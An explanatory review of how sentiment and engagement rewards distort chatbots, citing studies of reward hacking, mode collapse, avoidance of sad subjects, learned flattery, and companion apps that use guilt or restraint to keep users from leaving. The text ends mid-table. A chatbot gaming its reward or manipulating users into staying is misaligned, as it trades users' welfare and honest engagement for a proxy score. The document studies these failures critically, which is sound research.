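People tend to write more cheerfully when a conversation is going well, so cheerfulness can suggest that a conversation is good. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) found some support for this in their chat logs in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Replies that users had voted up were more positive than replies they had voted down, and users' next messages were more positive too. But when they trained a chatbot to sound positive, new users gave it the lowest quality rating of eight chatbots, each trained on a different reward. This looks like proxy decoupling, in which optimising a proxy destroys its earlier correlation with true quality.

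### How developers score sentiment

Jaques and colleagues measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a neural network that learned from a huge collection of tweets to predict which emojis the writers had used. For a message $u$, DeepMoji gives a probability $p_k(u)$ to each of 64 common emojis. The researchers gave each emoji a weight $w_k$, high for happy emojis and low for unhappy ones, and computed the score

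$$s(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k\, p_k(u).$$

Suppose a crying face has a weight of −1, a heart has a weight of 1, and all other emojis have a weight of zero. If DeepMoji gives a message of condolence a 60 per cent chance of a crying face and a 20 per cent chance of a heart, the message scores −0.4. The score is low because the message is about something sad, and a kinder or wiser condolence might not score higher.

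*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used two simpler classifiers. One, trained on tweets, labeled text as positive, neutral or negative. The other labeled it as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Both were unreliable on very short messages, so a reply counted as good only if the user's next message expressed the desired sentiment or emotion and had at least five words. Under this rule, the three-word message "Thanks, that helped" counts against the reply.

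As in the roller-coaster example, developers can apply a sentiment score to the chatbot's words or to the user's. Scoring the user's words rules out the crudest behaviour, cheerfulness about bad news, since few people respond well to it. But people write cheerfully about holidays and pets, so a chatbot can still raise the score by moving the conversation to pleasant subjects.

Both versions undervalue some good conversations. For example, a user might write that she cried all evening and feels a little better for talking about it. She may be grateful to the chatbot, but most of her message is sad.

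### Tone, subject and repetition

Training on sentiment can make a chatbot more positive in tone, more likely to avoid unpleasant subjects, or more repetitive, and each effect can occur without the others. If a user writes "my dog died", a chatbot that replies warmly and asks what the dog was like has a positive tone but stays on the subject. One that offers a sober sentence of sympathy and then asks about the weekend avoids the subject without sounding especially positive. One that tells every user how excited it is to meet new people is repetitive, as it would be if the stock phrase were gloomy.

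Avoidance is harder to detect than a more positive tone or repetition. A sentiment classifier can measure tone, and repeated words can be counted, but to detect avoidance someone has to identify the subject the user raised and check whether the reply stayed with it. Most of the evidence on sentiment rewards therefore concerns tone and repetition.

### A worked illustration of avoidance

Training can make a chatbot avoid sad subjects even when no rule forbids them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot can answer "my dog died" in three ways, and a classifier scores how positive each reply sounds. The penalised objective from the previous section multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results, where $R$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

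| Reply | Predicted sentiment | Before training | Trained with $\beta = 1$ | Trained with $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engages with the loss | 0.2 | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| Consoles, then changes the subject | 0.6 | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Deflects cheerfully | 0.9 | 10% | 16% | 54% |
| Average sentiment | | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the factors are $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, $e^{3} \approx 20$ and $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 1.6, 6.0 and 9.0, which add up to about 16.7. The engaged reply's share is 1.6 divided by 16.7, or about 10 per cent.

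A reply that engages with death or grief becomes less likely during training because its sad subject makes it score lower than the alternatives. Nothing in the reward refers to either subject. This happens even if the classifier makes no mistakes, since the reply does sound less positive.

A developer might try to correct for this by subtracting the average sentiment of conversations about bereavement from each reply's score. This has no effect, because it multiplies all three factors by the same number, which cancels out in the rescaling. The result depends only on the differences in score between replies to the same message.

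Rewarding the user's sentiment would change the outcome, but the chatbot would still usually avoid the subject. Suppose cheerful deflection annoys users, so the score for that response falls to 0.1, while the other two scores stay the same. With $\beta = 0.2$, the chatbot deflects cheerfully only 2 per cent of the time and engages with the loss 21 per cent of the time. It consoles the user and changes the subject the remaining 77 per cent of the time.

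Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without changing the chatbot's parameters. If the chatbot drafts four replies with the original probabilities and shows the one with the most positive wording, the user sees a reply that engages with the loss only when all four drafts do, which happens 13 per cent of the time. With 20 drafts, this happens about four times in 100,000.

The illustration also shows that avoidance does not have to reduce variety. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, is 0.90 before training, 1.01 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 with $\beta = 0.2$ (in natural logarithms), so by this measure the trained chatbots are slightly more varied than the original. Narrowing, a fall in the variety of subjects, tones or phrasings, appears only when the penalty is weaker still, as with $\beta = 0.05$, where the chatbot deflects cheerfully 99 per cent of the time.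 A developer who monitored only variety would miss the shift away from the user's loss with $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

Some grieving users would welcome a change of subject, and the second reply may be the best of the three for them. But the sentiment score does not distinguish them from users who want to talk about the dog.

### Training on 45,000 logged replies

Jaques and colleagues tested sentiment rewards in conversations with people. They collected 46,061 pairs of user message and bot reply on their website and had 45,179 left after removing profanity, one-character replies and invalid entries. The training was offline, meaning the chatbot learned from this fixed log and could not try new replies on users until training ended.

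They considered 30 possible rewards and kept the eight that were higher for upvoted than for downvoted replies: user sentiment, bot sentiment, user laughter, two measures of how closely the bot's reply matched the user's message, questions asked by the bot, and two penalties for repetition. They excluded conversation length because it was no higher for upvoted replies.

The chatbot writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), choosing from a vocabulary of 20,000. Training estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. This value is the reward expected from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

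$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the text that follows, and $\gamma = 0.5$ is the discount on later rewards. Most possible sentences do not occur in the fixed log, so their estimated values can be badly wrong, and taking the maximum favours those whose values are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the chatbot would try such a sentence, get a poor response and lower the estimate. In offline training, the error goes uncorrected and the formula spreads it to the estimates for earlier tokens.

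The researchers used two remedies. They computed each future value five times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and kept the lowest result. They also used the KL penalty described earlier, which they call KL-control, at a strength equivalent to $\beta = 2$.

One of the eight rewards gave a reply half a point for containing a question word and half a point for a question mark, on the theory that good listeners ask questions. Without the KL-control penalty, the chatbot asked questions all the time and made every sentence as long as the system allowed. Many of its questions made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?". The version with KL-control wrote plausible, markedly cheerful English, such as "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people."

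To compare the chatbots, the researchers recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants talked to each chatbot for at least six turns and rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for 600 ratings in all. With the eight rewards combined, the chatbots trained with KL-control did significantly better than those trained with earlier offline methods, but worse than the original language model, which had no reward training. The version that drew the most positive reactions from users averaged 1.98 for quality, compared with 2.65 for the original.

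The researchers also trained chatbots on one reward each, treating the two repetition penalties as a single reward and including a new one based on users' votes. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Chatbot | Quality | Diversity | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 4.05 ± 0.52 | 3.08 ± 0.53 |
| Rewarded for user's sentiment | 2.60 ± 0.49 | 2.90 ± 0.50 | 3.23 ± 0.55 |
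| Rewarded for its own sentiment | 1.90 ± 0.45 | 1.88 ± 0.52 | 3.20 ± 0.41 |
| Rewarded for user's laughter | 2.53 ± 0.47 | 3.05 ± 0.47 | 3.08 ± 0.48 |
| Rewarded for users' votes | 2.53 ± 0.51 | 2.88 ± 0.50 | 3.30 ± 0.45 |
| Rewarded for sharing words with the user | 2.58 ± 0.52 | 2.98 ± 0.50 | 3.08 ± 0.46 |
| Rewarded for similarity in meaning | 2.05 ± 0.41 | 2.38 ± 0.46 | 2.75 ± 0.46 |
| Rewarded for asking questions | 2.43 ± 0.52 | 2.63 ± 0.47 | 2.70 ± 0.48 |
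| Rewarded for avoiding repetition | 2.48 ± 0.45 | 2.95 ± 0.52 | 3.65 ± 0.61 |

The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment comes closest to a clear case of reward hacking. It sounded more positive than the original in conversations with new people, and it drew the most positive reactions from users of the eight chatbots on the researchers' combined measure. It also had the lowest ratings for quality and diversity. Its quality rating was 0.75 lower than the original's, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 1.4 if the ratings were independent.

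Rewarding the user's sentiment did much less damage. Quality was almost the same as for the original chatbot and slightly higher than for any other reward, though the differences are far smaller than the uncertainty. Diversity still fell by more than a point. The gap in diversity between the two sentiment-trained chatbots was also about one point, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.7. These intervals reflect only variation among ratings, not the possibility that another training run with the same reward could have produced a better or worse chatbot.

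All eight rewards lowered diversity, including the one for avoiding repetition, so rewarding sentiment cannot be the only cause. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the log was too small, and that the chatbots learned to stay within a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it, which may have made them repetitive. The reward-trained chatbots did repeat words more than the original, which supports part of this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether a larger log would have helped. The explanation also does not account for why rewarding the bot's own sentiment reduced diversity much more than most other rewards did. One possible reason is that a few stock phrases earn a high sentiment score in almost any conversation, whereas a reward for matching the user's words requires the reply to change with each message.

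An appendix reports similar results for a larger language model with extra training in tracking sentiment and meaning. After reward training on the user's sentiment, its diversity rating fell from 4.66 to 3.23 and its quality rating from 3.11 to 2.47. The appendix's ratings for single rewards repeat those in Jaques and colleagues' 2019 study of 14,232 pairs rather than coming from a new experiment. The larger model's noticeable drop in quality makes the case for rewarding user sentiment look weaker, although the user-sentiment version still had the highest quality rating of the reward-trained chatbots.

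The most consistent finding of the 2019 study was that all the chatbots trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. The researchers noticed this while reading the conversations, then confirmed it by counting stock phrases such as "you are not alone" and "that's a good idea". The reward did not include these phrases. The chatbots presumably used them because people in the log had responded well to them, much as a later chatbot at Meta learned to end messages affectionately because users reacted with hearts.

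None of these ratings measures whether a chatbot avoids certain subjects. The diversity score reflects users' impression of how varied a chatbot was, so a chatbot could score low for repeating itself even if it was discussing a sad subject, such as a dog's death. The language models were also tiny by current standards. The main one had 76.6 million parameters and could take in only the last five messages, so its weaknesses may be a poor guide to how a modern chatbot would respond to the same reward.

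### Choosing the most cheering of 20 replies

Pang and colleagues used a larger chatbot, Meta's public research chatbot BlenderBot, and a much larger log of conversations. Between August 2022 and January 2023, BlenderBot produced 3.1 million replies, and members of the public wrote 3.1 million messages to it. The researchers used this log to train reward models for six signals. For each test conversation, a version of BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters generated 20 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

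Three signals measured engagement: whether the user wrote back, whether the next message had at least 5 words, and whether it had at least 20. The other three required a message of at least 5 words that was also positive, positive or neutral, or joyful. The researchers also tried to predict how many messages and words would follow, but abandoned this because accuracy stayed below 60 per cent, when guessing would score 50. An earlier version of the paper, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), reports accuracy for the signals they kept, ranging from 60 per cent for positive-or-neutral messages to 76 per cent for messages of at least 20 words. The reward model for joy was 67.5 per cent accurate.

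Five paid annotators compared each selected reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply to the same conversation. In the table, the selected replies' lead is the percentage of comparisons they won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the replies for other characteristics, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time. One row is a control in which the chatbot picked the draft it assigned the highest probability.

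| How the reply was chosen | Annotators' lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic | Seeks information | Off-topic and seeks information | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Most probable draft | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 43.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
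| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 46.0% | 4.5% | 20.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 56.0% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Positive, 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 22.5% |

Selecting for joy cut the share of controversial replies from 17 to 8.5 per cent, while selecting for any user response raised it to 24.5 per cent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot selected for user responses may have provoked users into writing back. With 200 replies in each group, the fall for joy is larger than chance would usually produce. The 7.5-point rise is less certain, because it is slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two groups are independent.

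Fewer controversial replies could mean that the chatbot made fewer needless provocations or that it had stopped discussing difficult things. Pang and colleagues write that the change might prevent discussion of serious matters, such as anger at social injustice or unfortunate events in everyday life, but they did not test this. Their label covers what the reply contains, so a bland answer to an angry message about injustice would count as an improvement.

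Other columns offer some indirect evidence on whether the chatbot avoided sad or angry messages. If it often did, its replies should have gone off-topic more often, but that rate hardly changed when selecting for either joy or positive sentiment. Selecting for joy did increase the share of replies that were off-topic and also sought information, from 3 to 8 per cent. Sentiment is probably not the cause, even though an irrelevant question is one way to change the subject, because selecting only for messages of at least 5 words produced the same rise and selecting for positive messages produced almost none. The off-topic rate could also miss some avoidance, since a reply that offers sympathy before changing the subject might not count as off-topic.

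The case for rewarding sentiment is stronger here than in the smaller study by Jaques and colleagues. Annotators preferred the replies selected for joy to ordinary ones by 36.5 to 27 per cent, a statistically significant lead, with ties in the remaining comparisons. They also preferred replies selected for positive messages, and those selected for positive or neutral messages, though less clearly. Replies selected for any of these three feelings were unfriendly in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for ordinary replies. The difference is only six replies in 200, which could easily be chance. Replies selected for each of the three engagement signals were unfriendly more often than ordinary ones, though for one signal the difference was a single reply.

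Annotators may have preferred the replies selected for joy partly because each was chosen from 20 drafts, rather than because of the joy itself. When the researchers compared these replies with the most probable drafts, the lead shrank to four points and was no longer significant. The annotators also judged one reply at a time, so they could not notice if a chatbot answered every conversation in the same way or gradually moved away from whatever troubled the user.

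Selecting from 20 drafts is also a fairly mild form of optimisation. It cannot select a reply that the original chatbot would almost never write, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot is at most about 2. Pang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work and warned that it might need safeguards against reward hacking, because their reward models were imperfect.

### Every story ends in a wedding

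The best-known example of over-optimising a sentiment reward is an anecdote, not a published experiment. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, retells it from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. A team there accidentally over-optimised a GPT language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model eventually described a wedding party. The story usually led to the wedding in a plausible way, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

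The essay's account is secondhand and gives no training settings, count of the outputs or human ratings, so it cannot establish how common this behaviour was or how much training produced it. But the behaviour is what the exponential formula predicts when the penalty is too weak. If a classifier gives a wedding a score of 0.99 and a promotion at work a score of 0.97, training with $\beta = 0.2$ makes weddings about 10 per cent more likely relative to promotions than they were before. With $\beta = 0.002$, it multiplies their relative likelihood by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A sentiment classifier may well be slightly more confident about weddings than about other happy events, and with such a weak penalty that small difference would be enough to produce the behaviour.

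The reward also does not favour variety. Developers score each text separately, so a thousandth wedding story scores as high as the first. The average reward is highest when the model always produces the top-scoring text, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. Ratings of individual replies can miss the narrowing altogether, because a reader who saw only one of the stories might like it and rate it highly.

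### Narrowing after general preference training

Most developers of large chatbots train on people's preferences between replies (see the first section) rather than directly on sentiment. But people often prefer positive text, so preference training might have some of the same effects. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) tested this with book reviews. The researchers took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and asked language models to write up to ten reviews of each book. They then used a classifier to label every review as positive or negative.

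They counted the books whose reviews were more than 95 per cent positive. Each book had at most ten reviews, so every review of a counted book was positive.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, before any chat training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 trained to imitate example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
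| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Llama-2 was close to the human figure before chat training and far from it afterwards, so the extreme positivity did not come from the text it first learned from. Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a reward model of people's preferences) harms diversity the most. The comparison with Vicuna does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two chat models also learned from different examples. Imitation alone also produced a large part of the rise in positivity.

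In the same study, Wu and colleagues also measured subject matter, which is rarely done. They sorted the reviews into topics automatically and compared how often each topic appeared. A group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" was much rarer in Llama-2-chat's reviews than in those written by people. Since the books were the same, this suggests that the model's reviews left out some of the violence. Wu and colleagues think preference training was the likely cause, but they compared topics only between Llama-2-chat and human reviewers, so the result cannot show whether the gap appeared during preference training or was already there. Leaving a murder out of a book review is also not quite the same as changing the subject when a user mentions a death.

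Personas and more random sampling recovered only some of the lost variety. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-chat to write each review in a persona and used fairly random sampling, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent. More randomness soon produced unusable text, and at the highest setting with the plain request, only about half of the reviews were coherent enough to keep.

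In the essay that tells the wedding story, janus describes similar narrowing in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the model OpenAI had developed it from spread its answers fairly evenly. When asked whether bugs are real, it gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time. Janus first attributed the narrowing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used that method for this model, and added a correction.

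A chatbot's range can narrow without reinforcement learning against a reward model. A post titled *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* disputes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is especially to blame. Imitating example conversations was enough to make Vicuna's reviews far more positive than Llama-2's, which also suggests a broader cause. To isolate the effect of a sentiment reward, researchers would need to compare chatbots that had the same earlier training and differed only in the reward.

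Image generators trained on human preferences can also lose variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, by Fang, Wu and colleagues, reports that these models can converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures that score well. The paper classifies this as a form of reward hacking and attributes it to over-optimising biases in the reward model.

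A loss of variety does not always lower quality, though. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to solve programming problems. The models' correct solutions were much more alike than those written by people, but the models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct, and generally ran faster and used less memory. For a programming problem with a known right answer, a user loses little if everyone else gets the same solution. People who write to a companion chatbot about a death may need different replies, but a chatbot that gives them all the same comforting answer can still receive a high sentiment score each time.

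## Rewarding longer conversations and return visits

Engagement labels, such as whether the user writes again within ten minutes, ignore what she writes. For live tests, which last a week, Nie and colleagues use two slower measures. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user is active, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\#\{i : S_i > 0\}}.$$

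Here $n$ is the number of users in the test group, $D$ is the number of days, $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ was active on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is that user's total activity, such as messages sent. Depth excludes users who never wrote, so it can rise when light users leave. If five people send 2 messages each and another five send 20, depth is 11. If the first five stop using the app, depth rises to 20 although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

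Conversation length and return visits don't show why people keep using a chatbot. A user who sends 40 messages in an evening may be absorbed in a story, correcting misunderstandings, arguing with the chatbot, or staying because the character claimed it would be lonely without her. The log shows 40 messages in each case. Some people return every night out of habit. A reward model trained on these logs learns to predict whatever makes people write back, which may include provocation, as Pang and colleagues suspected.

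### Impulse and considered preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask why so many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. They model a company that wants only to make its users better off, but can observe only what they do. The company can still harm its users because people have two sets of preferences. Impulse, which psychologists call System 1, often decides whether to look at one more thing. Considered judgement, or System 2, weighs the time against other ways of spending it. The model measures users' welfare by their considered judgement, but the behaviour the company observes also reflects impulse.

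A simplified version for chatbots shows how engagement and welfare separate. Suppose each exchange is worth $v$ to the user as long as the conversation still has something to offer her, and costs her $W$, the value of what else she could do with the time. After each exchange, the conversation remains worthwhile with probability $q$. Once it has run dry, she would prefer to stop, but with probability $p$ impulse carries her on to another exchange. The average length $L$ of a conversation and her average welfare $U$ are then

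$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v}{1-q} - W L.$$

The first term of $L$ counts the worthwhile exchanges and the second counts the worthless ones. With the invented values $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, a chatbot that becomes harder to leave has these effects:

| Chance that impulse carries her on ($p$) | Worthwhile exchanges | Worthless exchanges | Length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
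| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 | −4 |

In the last row, she would be better off never opening the app, and if she can foresee this, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this pattern, in which changes to a platform steadily raise engagement, and the company sees only improvement in its data, until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

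Engagement can also rise because the conversations get better. In the second row, conversations average 14 exchanges. If better replies raise $q$ to 0.95, there are 20 worthwhile exchanges, the average length is 24, and welfare more than doubles to 36. If the company instead leaves $q$ alone and raises $p$ to about 0.93, the average length is also 24, but welfare falls to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude more generally that whether more engagement helps users depends on which features of the content changed to produce it.

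Return visits should be a better guide to welfare than conversation length, since people have more time to think before they open an app than before they answer a message, though they also open apps on impulse. Return visits are still a coarse guide, because the user in this example comes back whenever her welfare is above zero, whether it is 1 or 20.

### Longer conversations at Chai

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues tested engagement rewards on live users of Chai's app. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. A much smaller reward model chose among its draft replies. The setup is modest by current standards, but few companies have published as much detail about what they optimised and what happened.

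In the standard A/B test, the researchers compared average conversation length with and without the reward model over about twelve hours. For retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised thirty-day retention by more than 30 per cent. These gains came from different tests, although the paper's abstract presents the higher retention as a consequence of the longer conversations. The version with the highest retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent.

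The retention test compared three reward models, each trained to predict a different event.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A company that used conversation length as a quick proxy for return visits would therefore have picked the worst of the three reward models for retention. Based on the model above, one possible explanation is that rewarding a chatbot for avoiding replies that users reject makes conversations more worthwhile, while rewarding it for predicted continuation also favours replies that are merely hard to leave unanswered. The test was not designed to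 check this explanation.

The gains in conversation length showed no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement, and a tenfold larger reward model added about 5. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of 4 added nearly 14. But these reward models were trained to raise something close to length, so longer conversations are weak evidence of better quality. Length also depends on factors unrelated to the replies' content. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

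Irvine and colleagues calculated average conversation length using only conversations of up to 100 messages. Lengths on Chai roughly followed a heavy-tailed power law, and the average of such a distribution does not stabilise as more data are added. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2 per cent had more than 500, and 0.1 per cent, about 500 conversations, had more than 5,000. The cutoff made the measure stable but excluded the longest conversations, including any that had become compulsive.

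The paper has no separate measure of quality, and Irvine and colleagues did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time chatting. They argue that the purpose of a social chatbot is to engage and entertain, and that human ratings are subjective, expensive and hard to collect at scale. They report conversation length, retention and how often users asked for a different reply. Those requests fell by 8 or 9 per cent with each of the three reward models, a small sign that users were happier with individual replies. Star ratings might have provided another check, but 84 per cent were already the maximum of four, and the researchers used them only as another training label.

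### Fifteen versions at Meta

Three years later, Nie and colleagues published a much longer record, covering all 15 versions of Meta's character model. After the public launch, each of the eight new versions was A/B tested against the one already in use, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on each side. The table also shows win rates, the share of cases where a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. The team calculated these separately for conversations with the public and internal ones.

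| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

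The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4 per cent in depth, for version 13. Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but its figures support only six, because breadth fell slightly for version 8. That fall is well within the margin of error, as are several of the smaller gains. The versions also differed in more than their reward training. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only version, and version 10 began to send unrequested pictures.

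Version 12 is a case of over-optimisation in a live product. Its win rate on user traffic was the highest of any version, yet depth fell by 2.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −5.6 to −0.2, and breadth barely changed. On internal traffic, the reward model scored the old version higher. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot into a region where the reward model was unreliable, a failure known as extremal Goodhart.

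Their tests of the reward models make this plausible. They trained successive reward models on growing collections of annotators' choices and checked each one on batches collected later. For choices made during live chats with the characters, each model scored between 61 and 67 per cent on the newest batch in its training data, but 50 to 55 per cent on later batches, where guessing would score 50. Conversations evidently changed enough between batches to make a reward model outdated quickly. In a separate A/B test, training on conversations with the latest chatbot instead of earlier versions raised depth by 10.6 per cent.

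After version 12, the team set a ceiling of 65 per cent for reward-model win rates, with 60 per cent as the ideal. The team reports that later versions stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent on user traffic and was one of the most successful. Version 11 had also exceeded the ceiling. Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the gain in depth is only about 0.1. The difference between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the others. Nie and colleagues also treat a large difference as a warning sign, and it looks like the better of their two warning signs, although one failure is not enough to calibrate either.

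In version 12, the reward model's scores did not match engagement. Meta noticed because it measures engagement for every version. Engagement can also differ from what is good for users, and the same A/B tests cannot detect that. Version 13's 19.4 per cent gain would look the same in the test whether its characters had become better company or harder to leave. Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare, such as regret, loneliness or lost sleep. Some of their other figures do suggest real improvement. In mildly adversarial chats with internal testers, for example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8.

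The team also examined reward models that predict what users do, and found four biases that made them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the model favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights, so the model learns to value flattery.
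- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and requests for images, so the model can predict well just by recognising the kind.
- The model relies too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed before the reply.

The last two biases can make a reward model look more useful than it is. The kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood help to predict which logged replies earned a good reaction, but they are the same for every draft of the next reply, so they cannot show which draft is best.

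Reward training also changed the chatbot's style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the chatbot copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns. Fixing the reward model is therefore not enough if the training conversations contain the same habit. The evidence for the released versions is less clear. The paper's main text describes a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12 that the team later corrected, but the appendix shows emojis in 15.9 and 16.7 per cent of those versions' replies, below the 20.2 per cent for version 10. The appendix gives no figures for later versions.

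Replies also became more cheerful. The share with positive sentiment rose from 47.3 per cent in version 1 to 63.0 per cent in version 8, with about half of the rise before the public launch. The appendix does not report sentiment after version 8, so it cannot show whether replies became even more cheerful as engagement rose sharply in versions 11, 13 and 14. Replies became somewhat less varied too. The characters overused stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" until the team filtered them out of the training data and cut repetitive phrases by 60 per cent.

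### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations favours replies that persuade users to stay after they have said goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond to farewells. The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

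They then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to a goodbye from each. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them read each reply and looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something she would miss
- claiming to be hurt by her departure
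- pressing her for an answer
- ignoring the goodbye
- restraining her, for example by pretending to grab her arm

| App | Replies using at least one tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average of the first five apps. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which served as a contrast. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31.2 per cent. The audit covers only the first few minutes of new chats in which a language model played the user, so it doesn't measure how often the apps' regular users encounter the tactics.

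An experiment with 1,161 US adults tested whether the tactics work. Participants talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4, chose a farewell from a short list, and received one of six replies at random. They could then end the conversation by pressing a button or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
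| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
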